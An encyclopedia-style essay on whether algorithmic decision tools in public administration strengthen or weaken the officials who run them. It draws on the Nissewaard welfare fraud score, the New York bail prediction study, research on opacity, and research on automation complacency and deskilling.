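# The paradox of control in algorithmic governance: do automated decision tools empower or disempower the people who run them?

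## What it means to control a decision tool, and why its use is called a paradox

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer procedures to order social life according to rules. The overview article *Algorithmic governance* applies the term to social media platforms and employers as well as to states. In public administration, courts, police forces, welfare offices and immigration services use software to make official decisions or advise on them. Such software is a decision tool, whether its output is a risk score, a ranking or a recommendation. Institutions adopt decision tools to see more of what they govern and to steer it better. Critics answer that the same tools hide the reasons for decisions in systems that nobody in the institution can read or correct, so the institution loses control by trying to gain it, which is called the paradox of control.

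The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard, near Rotterdam, shows what the critics have in mind. Until about 2018, its investigators reviewed the file of everyone on social assistance every year to check that they were eligible. With about 2,300 people, including family members, and three hours a file, this took nearly 7,000 hours a year. The municipality then hired Totta Data Lab, an Amsterdam company, whose software scored each recipient's risk of fraud or some other irregularity. After that, investigators opened only the ten highest-scoring files each quarter. Marjolein Hoff, the municipality's data protection officer, was satisfied with the change, which she described in a public statement of August 2020, Gemeente Nissewaard's *De FG over gebruik algoritmen*. She concluded that the municipality could explain what happened to people's data, and it was the first of more than thirty public bodies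 to complete a particular outside ethics review without being advised to change anything.

It was harder to explain why the software had picked out a given family. The score came from 500 decision trees (branching series of questions about a person's record), which according to Hoff covered more than a billion combinations of behaviour. The supplier conceded in Totta Data Lab's *Technische documentatie voorspelmodel bijstandsfraude* (2020) that algorithms of this sort give users too little information about the reasons for a score. In 2020 it switched to a method that lists the characteristics that contributed most to each person's score. One man in its sample output, with a score of 0.80, was single, had drawn benefit for over fifteen years, and had more than five children. TNO, a Dutch research institute, found that it was hard to check whether the company was meeting its legal obligations,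 and that the program gave different results from the same input. A list of reasons for a score is of little use if a second run on the same file may produce a different score. By the time the government relayed TNO's findings to parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Kent (SP)* (2021), Nissewaard had stopped using the score.

According to NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021), Nissewaard was one of at least 25 Dutch municipalities profiling their residents with predictive systems at the time, and three of the others (Brielle, Deventer and Goirle) also drew up risk profiles of people on social assistance.

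### Written rules and learned rules

A rule-based decision tool applies rules that people wrote and that other people can read. A program that works out a benefit from income and family size is one example, however long the program. The Nissewaard score, which decided who got a visit from an investigator, was a learned model, meaning that machine learning derived its rule from past data and nobody wrote it. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, point out that machine learning involves two algorithms. People write a training algorithm that sets out how to learn from data, and this produces the learned model, which applies a rule to new cases.

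In Nissewaard the company took the records of past and present recipients, marked those in which investigators had found an irregularity, and trained several statistical methods on three quarters of the data. It then tested them on the remaining quarter by counting how many of the ten people with the highest scores had broken the rules. Neural networks did no better than picking names at random, so the company dropped them. No experienced investigator wrote down what makes a file suspicious. Hoff's statement is misleading because it describes the algorithms as following a series of instructions from the municipality, based on earlier fraud cases. That sounds much more like a rule-based tool than what the supplier's documentation describes. If the municipality's own privacy supervisor could give this impression, the councillors probably didn't understand well what they had bought.

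Rotterdam had a model of the same type from 2017 to 2022. According to the entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, Algoritmeregister's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, it estimated the chance that a payment was unlawful from the records of people whom officials had investigated in earlier years. Such a model cannot learn from people whom nobody investigated.

Tools that follow written rules can also do harm. The Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) warns in *Algoritmes getoetst* that simple algorithms can have consequences for citizens as great as those of complex ones. It is also not always clear what counts as a decision tool. A task force that New York City set up in 2018 to advise on automated decision systems spent its first months failing to agree on a definition and debated whether an Excel spreadsheet would count, Levy and colleagues report.

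A tool may advise an official or replace one. Norway pays child benefit without involving a caseworker. Software finds the eligible families in government databases and sends the money. Raso and Adelmant's *Bureaucracy* compares this with a Canadian tool that sorts tourist visa applications from China and India. The Canadian software approves low-risk applications by itself and passes the rest to an official, so it decides some cases and advises on others. Nissewaard's score was only advisory. Hoff stressed that the municipality took no measures against anyone until an investigator had reviewed the file.

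*Algorithmic governance* combines this distinction with a second one, between tools that people can inspect and tools that they cannot, to define four types. A system in which people make the decisions is "autonomy-friendly" if they can inspect the tool and "trust-based" if they cannot. A fully automated tool is "licensed" if people can inspect it and "out-of-control" if they cannot. Under this scheme, Nissewaard ran a trust-based system. The label depends on whose access is considered. For example, the police of North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany developed their own software for predicting crime, and only they can inspect it.

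The distinction between advice and automation can also break down in practice, even when a tool's formal status stays the same. A tool remains advisory only as long as officials are able and willing to override it, meaning to depart from its advice. They may instead show automation bias, deferring unduly to the tool's output despite evidence against it. Or they may show selective adherence, following the advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes.

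### Why governments both want discretion and distrust it

Officials can override a tool only if they have discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful decisions in a case. Judges, caseworkers and police officers have a good deal of it. Scholars often call these front-line officials, who decide individual cases, street-level bureaucrats. Governments allow them discretion because no legislator can foresee every case. Hoff gives the example of a high-scoring claimant who is under 51 and has missed several appointments without giving a reason, and whose name has turned up more than three times in connection with owning a vehicle. This pattern may point to an undeclared trade in cars or have an innocent explanation, and legislators cannot write a rule in advance that distinguishes the two.

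The same freedom also allows laziness, prejudice and bribery. Raso and Adelmant describe bureaucracy as a way of distributing authority to decide, and they trace much of the demand for new technology to a low opinion of the people who hold that authority. Critics portray officials as slow and capricious. Governments have responded with performance targets, workplace surveillance and regular reports to superiors, and more recently have moved parts of the decision into software. In India, supporters of the national digital identity system, Aadhaar, promised that it would remove the middlemen who stood between citizens and their benefits.

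Levy and colleagues add two motives specific to local government in the United States. Cities and counties have many duties and shrinking grants, so anything that promises more work for less money appeals to them. They also make decisions that voters can trace to one office or even one person, such as the judge who released a particular defendant, and a tool that looks objective offers some protection from blame.

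A decision tool is therefore also a means of controlling officials. When a manager gains control through it, a caseworker may lose some, even if everyone in the office fully understands how the tool works.

### The four parts of control

Controlling a decision tool means being able to set its goals, see what it does, change or stop it, and answer for the result. Front-line officials, their managers, the tool's designers, its supplier and the political head of the institution (such as a minister or mayor) may each have some of these abilities and lack others.

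Designers often end up setting a tool's aim, even though this sounds like a task for politicians. Santa Clara County in California decides which homeless people should come first for permanent housing with a tool that predicts who will cost public services most in the coming year. Levy and colleagues observe that this choice of target is an ethical decision. It may be defensible, since high cost often goes with high need, but it could give lower priority to young people who cost little now and will suffer longer. If nobody settles such questions beforehand, the people who build the model settle them by picking a variable. Something like this happened in Nissewaard, where the supplier tried counting a past case as an irregularity whenever the investigation had saved the municipality money. In tests this raised the average number of correct names in the top ten from five to six. Totta Data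 Lab reports it as a technical improvement, but it also changed what the municipality was looking for.

One part of control is visibility, which means seeing what a tool does and why. Its absence, opacity, may come from secrecy, a lack of skill or the complexity of a learned model. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) makes visibility a condition of using AI in public offices, requiring that people whose work an AI system augments be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. But people in different posts need to see different things. An investigator needs to know the reason for a particular score, while a manager needs to know whether people with high scores break the rules more often than others, which can be found by counting. Before 2020, Nissewaard had almost no information on the reasons for particular scores but some evidence on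 the manager's question, since investigators had found irregularities with the score's help in 2018 and 2019.

People at several levels can change or stop a tool. An official can override it in one case, a manager can change how many files go to investigators, a supplier can retrain the model, and a political head can end the contract. Human oversight is a person's review of the tool's output in a particular case, with power to change the decision. Institutional oversight is review of whether and how an institution should use the tool, before it starts and while it runs. In Nissewaard, investigators exercised human oversight over every file they opened, but this gave them no occasion to discover that the same input could yield different scores. Only an inquiry into the algorithm itself, which the municipality commissioned, revealed this.

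Answering for the result means explaining a decision to those entitled to an explanation, and bearing the consequences if it was wrong. The Dutch government told parliament that the law gave this responsibility to Nissewaard's mayor and aldermen, with the municipal council to check them. The mayor and aldermen had to answer for a score whose workings were hard even for outside experts to check. In other cases, people who could explain a tool decline to answer for it. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of front-line workers, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues note that the algorithm had applied the rules that decision-makers gave it.

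### The paradox as an argument

With these parts in hand, the paradox can take the form of a short argument:

1. Institutions adopt decision tools in order to see and steer more.
2. Learned models decide by rules that nobody wrote and that hardly anyone can read.
3. Whoever cannot see how a decision comes about cannot correct it.
4. So the adoption of such tools reduces the control that it was meant to increase.

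The ambition in (1) is much older than computers. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, start from the political scientist James Scott's account of how modern states made their populations "legible", for example by imposing surnames so that they could tax individuals. Paper bureaucracy did this with broad categories and lost much local knowledge. They argue that machine learning comes from the same impulse to control, and that it partly replaces paper bureaucracy and partly builds on it. Its categories are narrower, lose less information and shift as new data come in. Unlike "married" or "Irish", they often don't match any group that a person would recognise.

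This bears on (2) and (3), because correction used to depend on people knowing how an institution had classified them. Anyone with a map could see that American lenders were refusing whole Black neighbourhoods. A credit score built from many weak signals is much harder to contest, and Farrell and Fourcade say that even the specialists who design such systems are often mystified by how they work. Most of their evidence concerns lenders and platform companies, which pursue commercial aims. A welfare office has to apply a statute and may have to defend its decisions in court, so opacity that a platform company can tolerate is a serious defect in a welfare office.

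*AI governance in the public sector* (Kuziemski and Misuraca, 2020) describes a related problem, a "double bind" for the state. Governments have a duty to protect citizens from harmful algorithms, but they are also tempted to use algorithms to become more efficient. This conflict of roles would remain even if every tool were easy to understand. Both roles appear in the Dutch government's answer on Nissewaard, in which the responsible state secretary supported data-driven enforcement, insisted on legal safeguards, and denied having any power to make other municipalities stop. The paradox and the double bind also make each other worse, since an institution that cannot understand its own tools is poorly placed to judge anyone else's.

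The argument is incomplete without evidence that the institution could see and correct its decisions better before the tool arrived, since otherwise control can't have gone down. In Nissewaard, an investigator who had spent three hours on a file could presumably say what was wrong with it. It is much less certain that any manager could tell whether 2,300 such judgements were consistent.

Those who hold that decision tools strengthen the people in charge point to this gap and mainly dispute (3). They say people can correct a tool without reading it, by comparing its inputs with its outputs and changing the tool when the results are bad. They also say that (2) covers only some of the tools in use, since many run on written rules. Those who hold that the tools weaken the people in charge accept all four steps and would widen (2) to include written rules that a supplier keeps secret.

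According to a third view, (4) is wrong because control moves from some of these people to others. The conclusion treats the institution as a single controller that either gains or loses control, but different people hold the four parts of control, and each part can move separately. In Nissewaard the investigators lost the choice of whom to investigate. Their managers got a ranked list, the supplier got a large say in what counted as suspicious, and the mayor and aldermen remained answerable for all of it.

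## The view that decision tools strengthen those in charge

People who think decision tools strengthen institutions usually start with the officials the tools advise or replace. In a large welfare agency, hundreds of caseworkers decide claims using their own judgment, and managers have little idea how any of them reach their decisions. Managers can read the reasons on file, but they can't give the same caseworker the same claim again with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes.

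Coglianese makes this case at length in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. One of its examples is a Dallas office of the Social Security Administration, where approval rates for disability claims ranged from under 10% to over 90% among the fifteen busiest judges. The agency sharply disputed parts of the study behind these figures, and such a spread proves inconsistency only if the judges had similar cases. But it is hard to believe that differences between the cases explain the whole spread.

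Coglianese concludes that government already runs on human algorithms, which can be just as complex, inscrutable and prone to bias as automated ones. The reasons officials give may be rationalisations of decisions they based on intuition or stereotype. A machine-learning model should therefore be compared with the office as it is, rather than with one where everyone's reasoning is clear.

The report credits machine learning with four advantages over officials: accuracy, capacity, speed and consistency. Its example of accuracy is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which collects injury reports from 200,000 businesses and has to code each one by categories such as occupation, event and type of injury. The bureau's software assigns 81% of the codes and is on average more accurate than a trained human coder. Capacity matters because people have trouble weighing more than about four variables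 at once. Speed matters because of the volume of work. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, received over 22 million public comments on a proposal on internet regulation, too many for any staff to read.

Capacity and speed mostly save labour. Consistency affects control more directly, because a manager who finds an error in a single system can correct it for every case at once. Coglianese warns that not every algorithm has these advantages, and Nissewaard's score gave different results from the same input.

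An auditor can also experiment on a tool by changing the claimant's sex or postcode in a real file, running it again and comparing the scores. This is easy to do for thousands of files overnight. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove for reasons like this, since they force people to be specific about things that a human decision-maker leaves vague. They add that this requires suitable legal rules. Sunstein (2020), a co-author, concedes in the summary of a later paper that algorithms, as currently used, can increase the risk of discrimination.

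These experiments are the main answer to step (3) of the paradox, the claim that nobody can correct a decision without seeing how it is made. Coglianese accepts that people can hardly ever work out how a learned model arrived at its rule, and that an official cannot use the model to give a compelling reason for a particular result. But a data scientist can shuffle the values of one variable among all the cases and measure how much worse the predictions become. This shows a manager which variables matter in the model, though it does not explain any single score.

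### The bail study

Much of the optimism about learned models in government goes back to research on bail in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) asked whether a model could predict better than judges which defendants would fail to return to court. They chose bail because the law makes the decision depend on a prediction. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, so its headline figures for crime in New York refer to missed court dates.

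Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They set aside about 200,000 cases for a final check, trained the model on four fifths of the rest, and measured its performance on the remaining 110,938. The model combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

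Judges released 73.6% of all defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those failed to appear. To test whether judges had misjudged the risk or were just reluctant to jail people, the researchers compared lenient judges with stricter ones, which was possible because cases were assigned to judges more or less at random. A stricter judge who ranked defendants well would jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

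The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release gave better results than the judges achieved. This is probably the study's best evidence for the value of consistency, because the model imitated the judges but did so consistently.

The simulated policy ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases the lowest-risk first. If it released as many defendants as the judges did, crime would fall by 24.7%. If it kept crime at the same level, the share of defendants detained would fall from 26.4% to 15.4%. A similar exercise covered 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties and counted new arrests as well as missed court dates. It found smaller gains of 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

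Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if judges had released them, so for these estimates Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The assumption fails if judges detain people for good reasons that are missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo. The researchers therefore also calculated a worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient fifth of judges had jailed would have failed to appear. The fall in crime was then 58.3% of the original estimate, or about 14%, and the fall in detention was 44.2% of the original. These effects are still large, but they depend on judges following every recommendation, and real judges may overrule a score for good or bad reasons.

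Citations tend to leave out such qualifications. Coglianese cites the study for the claim that algorithms can reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime, because they predict reoffending more accurately. The passage does not mention that the policy was simulated or that the model predicted missed court dates.

The model's gains were 25% larger than those of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each variable a fixed weight. A city that chose logistic regression so its own staff could read the formula would still have kept about four fifths of the benefit. The trade-off between accurate predictions and a readable formula was therefore smaller than the paradox suggests.

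Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, extended the optimism to regulation, medicine and education. They calculated the public benefit per dollar of net government cost for algorithms in these fields and in criminal justice. The ratio was infinite in every case because the algorithms paid for themselves. Even so, they call for more development and careful evaluation, and say their figures don't necessarily justify wide adoption.

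### Moving the cut-off

Besides accurate predictions, a score offers managers a way to make decisions more consistent. The most lenient fifth of New York's judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer. A defendant's chance of release depended a good deal on which judge was sitting that day, though no one had decided that the city should have both a lenient and a strict policy. With a score, someone can choose a single threshold for all defendants.

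Suppose a benefits agency has 100,000 scored cases and 400 caseworkers, and investigates the 5,000 cases with the highest scores, or the top 5%. If the budget shrinks, a manager can move the cut-off to the top 3%, which immediately reduces the number to 3,000. Without the score, each caseworker would be choosing 12 or 13 cases from a caseload of 250, and the manager would have to ask all 400 of them to choose seven or eight instead. Some would ignore the instruction and others would cut too many cases. Even if everyone complied, one caseworker might keep a case that was less suspicious than one another caseworker dropped.

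The manager can also estimate how many violations the agency will miss after the change. Suppose that past investigations found a violation in 30% of cases in the top 3%, and in 15% of those between the top 3% and the top 5%. Lowering the cut-off from the top 5% to the top 3% then means 2,000 fewer investigations and about 300 missed violations. The political head of the agency can decide whether this trade-off is acceptable and defend the decision in public.

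The agency may be better off hiring more investigators than improving its score. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) generalizes this choice, showing for several statistical models when better predictions do more good than extending a service to more people.

### Why the score may not track the outcome

All this gives the manager exact control over a score. But the agency wants less fraud, and moving the cut-off helps only as far as the score tracks fraud. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes five mismatches between the assumptions behind machine learning and the conditions in which public bodies make decisions.

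A model can become less accurate when the population changes. One trained on one region's job seekers may do badly in another region, or in the same region after a pandemic. People also adapt, for instance by changing whatever they think attracts an audit. The manager won't notice these problems from the number of cases selected, because the top 3% of 100,000 cases is 3,000 even if the scores are useless. Someone has to keep comparing predictions with results, and many public bodies are short of technical staff to do it.

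The label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, may also be biased. Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a convenient record instead, such as arrests in place of crimes. These records partly measure what the institution did. In a hypothetical example, two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 break the rules. Last year investigators checked 600 people at random in North and 200 in South, and caught 60 and 20. If the database lists everyone else as honest, the recorded violation rate will be 6% in North and 2% in South. A model trained on this data will treat living in North as a sign of fraud, although the true rate is 10% in both districts.

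The agency will then send more investigators to North and catch more people there, and those cases will go into the data for the next model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe the same loop in predictive policing, where extra patrols can raise the number of arrests regardless of the true level of crime. More data of the same type does not help. In the example, a designer could avoid the error by training only on people who had been investigated, since 10% of them broke the rules in each district. Rotterdam trained its model on such people, but this works only if investigators chose them in much the same way everywhere.

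Past decisions can distort the data even when the label is right. Suppose an employment office gave training to people at high risk of long unemployment, and the training helped them find jobs. A model trained on the office's records will rate similar people as low risk, and the office may then withdraw the training that made the risk low. To prevent this, the designer has to estimate what would have happened without the training. That requires either a randomised trial, which may be too expensive or unethical, or assumptions that nobody can fully test.

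Public bodies also tend to have several goals, while a model usually predicts one thing. The US Internal Revenue Service wants to raise revenue and deter evasion within a limited budget. It has disproportionately audited people on low incomes, which is cost-efficient, although people on high incomes misreport more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted-payoff bias. They limited it by studying bail, where the law narrows what a judge may consider. They say it would be foolish to draw similar conclusions about sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse also matter.

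When a tool only advises, an official still makes the decision. Some officials ignore the scores and others rely on them too much. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research on a child-protection hotline in which less experienced staff relied on the risk score more than senior staff did. In such an office, the manager's figure of 3,000 is only the number of recommendations, which officials may or may not follow.

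### The New Public Analytics

The legal scholar Karen Yeung gives a much darker account of the same ambition in *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration* (2023). She uses "New Public Analytics" to refer to the spread of data-driven tools, both rule-based and learned, through government since about 2010. The name alludes to the New Public Management, a movement of the Thatcher and Reagan years that brought market mechanisms and business methods into public services.

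Yeung lists seven traits of the newer movement. It governs through algorithms, draws its theory from data science, depends on large databases, automates work people used to do, and develops its systems by continual trial and error. It copies commercial technology firms and promises better processes rather than any particular social goal. Its systems pursue whatever is optimal "from the perspective of the system's director".

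Yeung and the optimists agree that people at the top want to see everything from the centre, and that decision tools offer the prospect of doing so. She objects that the results may be bad for everyone else. One of her examples is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit whose designers wanted to let policymakers reward or punish detailed combinations of circumstances and behaviour. Claimants normally had to apply online but could not appeal online. Such arrangements certainly give a government more control over claimants.

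She is less sure that the director makes the important choices. As in Nissewaard, technical developers often make them, and may not realise that they are making policy. Developers who constantly revise a system may also resist documenting every change. This weakens the claim that a tool leaves a record, because a system can log every score it produces while nobody writes down why it predicts one thing and not another.

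Yeung also points out that a system can work perfectly and still fail to achieve its purpose. A contact-tracing app that correctly warned everyone who had met a Covid patient might not reduce infections, because people could ignore the warning. She presents her observations as tentative impressions, mostly of British administration, and accepts that officials always had to make value judgements when delivering services. Her evidence shows that software can hide these judgements, but not how often it hides them more than the old paper procedures did.

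### Measuring and repairing faults

Defenders of decision tools can accept most of these criticisms. They reply that people can usually repair a fault they can measure. Coglianese expects problems such as bias to be more visible in software than in officials, and thinks a biased algorithm may be easier to fix than deeply ingrained human biases.

Research on tax audits supports this. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues report that, even without an explicit fairness rule, audits fall much more equitably across income groups when a model predicts how much income a person has misreported instead of how likely the person is to have misreported any. It is hard to think of an instruction to thousands of auditors that would have such a precise effect. Biased labels can also be checked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers compared a child-protection tool's scores with injury records from a children's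 hospital, a measure of harm from outside the agency.

The reply is convincing where an outside measure exists and someone has the time and skill to use it. Coglianese admits that the skill is scarce, and that so few AI specialists go into government that statistics on where they work rarely include government.

Consistency can also make a model's faults harder to find. Kleinberg and colleagues could assess New York's judges because the judges disagreed. Lenient judges released people whom strict ones would have jailed, and court records showed what those people did. If every judge had followed one cut-off, everyone above it would have been jailed, and nobody would have learned when the model was wrong about them. The benefits agency has this problem below its cut-off, because it never looks at the other 97,000 cases and so cannot count the fraud its score misses. It could investigate a few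 hundred of them at random, though most visits would find nothing. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing a random sample of the defendants it considers most likely to flee.

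## The view that decision tools weaken those in charge

The case for decision tools assumes that someone compares the scores with the results, notices errors, and can repair or withdraw the tool. People who think the tools weaken institutions doubt that an institution will have such a person for long. Officials may be unable to see how the tool produces a score, and after a few years of good scores they may stop checking. By the time something goes wrong, the office may have nobody left who can do the work without the software.

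### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine learning, and much of the later literature uses her scheme. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper about AI in medicine, calls the three kinds intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

Concealment means that a developer keeps the training data, the algorithm or other parts of the system inside the organisation. Bailey (2016), in *Welcoming Our New Algorithmic Overlords?*, describes the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison for eluding the police. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, had rated Loomis high-risk, and his lawyer argued that the defence could not challenge the score without access to the proprietary algorithm. The secrecy also affected the judge, who had the score but not the formula behind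 it.

Technical illiteracy means that an official can look at the model but does not understand it. Nissewaard's data protection officer, who described a learned model as if it followed the municipality's instructions, may have been in this position. Cognitive mismatch arises from the model itself. A learned model combines many variables in whatever way best fits the data, while people reason with a few factors that mean something to them.

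*The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests a different response to each kind of opacity. A law or contract could in principle remove secrecy, but this is hard because secrecy protects the interests of companies and governments. Education and independent experts who advise the people affected would reduce illiteracy. Addressing complexity requires a model that people can interpret, which may be less accurate. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell's main point was that a remedy for one kind of opacity may do nothing for another.

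Complexity would have remained an obstacle in Nissewaard even if the municipality had bought the code outright and hired a good statistician to read it. The statistician could follow one claimant through a single decision tree in perhaps a minute, but following the claimant through all 500 would take more than eight hours, far longer than an investigator used to need for the whole file. The statistician would then have 500 small results and still no reason that anyone could put in a letter. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the same point about larger models, which have too many connections for even a competent person to examine.

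This also makes errors harder to correct. If a written rule is wrong, someone can find the line and change it. *Soul of a new machine*, an article on learned models in public administration, argues that operators cannot trace how such a model reached its output and can judge it only by how well it predicts. It adds that getting a model to unlearn something is much harder than getting it to learn. Bailey notes that conventional software can also become hard to follow as programmers keep adding rules and exceptions.

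*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers control the extent of this opacity, because they choose the algorithm, and that models people can understand often perform nearly as well as opaque ones. In the New York bail study, too, a readable formula would have kept most of the gain. Useful disclosures are often possible even when nobody can explain the model. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017), based on interviews in the public sector, offers some evidence against the idea that public bodies mostly run secret software they don't understand. It found that many bodies had built their models in-house or commissioned them and kept the intellectual property, and that most interviewees were well aware of the technical problems that researchers worry about.

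Those interviews are almost a decade old, and people who can talk knowledgeably about their models are probably not typical of the caseworkers who receive the scores. But the interviews do suggest that an institution can avoid secrecy and lack of skill if it is willing to pay. Complexity is also avoidable wherever a simpler model does the job, so an office that buys a model nobody can understand in such a case has chosen to give up visibility. It may even have wanted the opacity, which can help decision-makers avoid accountability, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* points out.

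### Watching a system that usually works

Visibility is of little use if people stop looking, and the classic account of why they stop comes from industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes it as a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce.

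Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable and inefficient. But designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble once the system is running. Designers also leave the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks they could not work out how to automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge thought that people could do neither well. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but somebody still has to notice if it fails.

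A deeper difficulty is that the operator must check an automatic system that the plant installed because it does the job better than the operator. The computer uses more information and works faster, so the operator cannot follow each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

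Caseworkers at an agency that uses fraud scores are in much the same position. Suppose the score is wrong in one case out of 50 and a caseworker reviews 25 cases a day. The caseworker will see a wrong score every other day on average, without being told which one it is. It is sensible to assume that any particular score is right, but a caseworker who always does so will usually be correct and never catch an error.

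People who supervise a reliable but imperfect system become complacent and rely on it too much. Research on aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants has found this in experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it. Researchers who apply this work to learned models call it the control problem. The problem seems to be worse when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in most benefits offices. It is most dangerous with tools that are good enough for people to stop checking them but still wrong often enough to do harm. People keep checking tools they distrust, and complacency hardly matters with nearly perfect tools, such as a car's automatic transmission.

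A whole institution can become complacent in the same way. A risk assessment system introduced in Washington, D.C. in 2004 stayed in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. People had long assumed that somebody had rigorously validated it.

Offices differ from control rooms in time pressure and feedback. A caseworker who has doubts can put a file aside until tomorrow, whereas the operator of a nuclear reactor may have seconds to act. But a fault in a plant eventually shows up as heat, pressure or a spoiled batch, while there may be no sign that a wrong score has cleared a fraudster or led to an investigation of an honest family. Control-room research can't settle whether officials become as deferential as pilots, which has to be tested in experiments on officials.

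### Dividing the work

If people can't be trained out of complacency, an institution may be able to arrange the work so that complacency does less harm. The researchers who named the control problem describe three options, which can be combined. An institution can wait until a tool is clearly better than a competent person before using it for serious decisions. It can use a visibly imperfect tool as a second opinion, since people will stay alert to its faults. Or it can split the decision into parts and leave each part entirely to either the software or a person. The researchers consider this third option the most promising. It gives the official real work instead of monitoring, but it requires software that is better than people at its own part, because nobody will check that part case by case.

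Their example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment and lost earnings after an injury, regardless of fault. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it was preparing a system built on 12 million earlier claims. The software would check that a form was complete and try to match the accident to a known type, such as a fall or a rugby injury. A trained model would then estimate the probability that the claim should succeed, and the software would accept any claim that scored above a threshold. A second model would rate the complexity of the rest. The software would accept the simple ones and send the complex ones to staff, along with any claim that had failed an earlier check.

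The software could accept claims but could not decline them. This removed most of the danger to claimants, who would get either a quick yes or a human decision. It also limited the financial risk. Staff had been declining about 80,000 claims a year, so even software that accepted every claim would have overridden no more than about 80,000 of their decisions a year.

This seems a good design for injury claims, but it is harder to copy where a favourable decision can hurt someone else, as when a court releases a defendant. The design also leaves staff with only the difficult claims. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. A new employee who never handles an ordinary claim will have little to compare unusual ones with.

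Another idea is to insert occasional deliberate errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Supporters expect this to keep people alert, but Bainbridge thought it a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. Both sides have a point, since a reviewer who trusts the system less will check more. But by adding errors, the agency gives up some of the accuracy it bought the tool for. If reviewers end up redoing every case, the tool may also save no labour. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

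### Losing the way back

An institution that cannot inspect how its tool works or monitor it properly can still switch it off, as Nissewaard did. This form of control depends on having another way to do the work.

The alternative may disappear partly because skills fade. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator could move a plant to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner made the output swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, the experienced operator gradually becomes a beginner again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Knowledge also fades without use, and people learn it properly only by using it and finding out whether they were right.

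In an office, the loss of skill could take years to show. The first officials to use a score have decided hundreds of cases without it, so they recognise a strange result. Their successors have seen only files with a score attached. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the first generation of automated plants was "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. If that is right, human oversight works best in the first few years, when an institution is most likely to evaluate it. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

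Staff cuts can also make it harder for an agency to stop using automated tools. *Ready or Not, AI Government Is Already Here* (Ruehl, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which manages property and purchasing for the US government, announced plans in April 2026 to automate one million hours of work a year. The agency had cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. At about 2,000 hours a year per employee, a million hours is the work of 500 people. If the automated systems disappoint, the agency can cancel them quickly, but rehiring and training 500 people would take much longer.

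Nissewaard illustrates, on a small scale, how a tool can become difficult to drop. Opening forty files a year, at three hours each, takes 120 hours instead of nearly 7,000. Once a municipality has given the other 6,880 hours to different work, it can drop the score only by finding that time again or by checking far fewer people than it used to. Nissewaard did drop its score after about three years, but a national agency that had reorganised around a tool for twenty years would find this harder.

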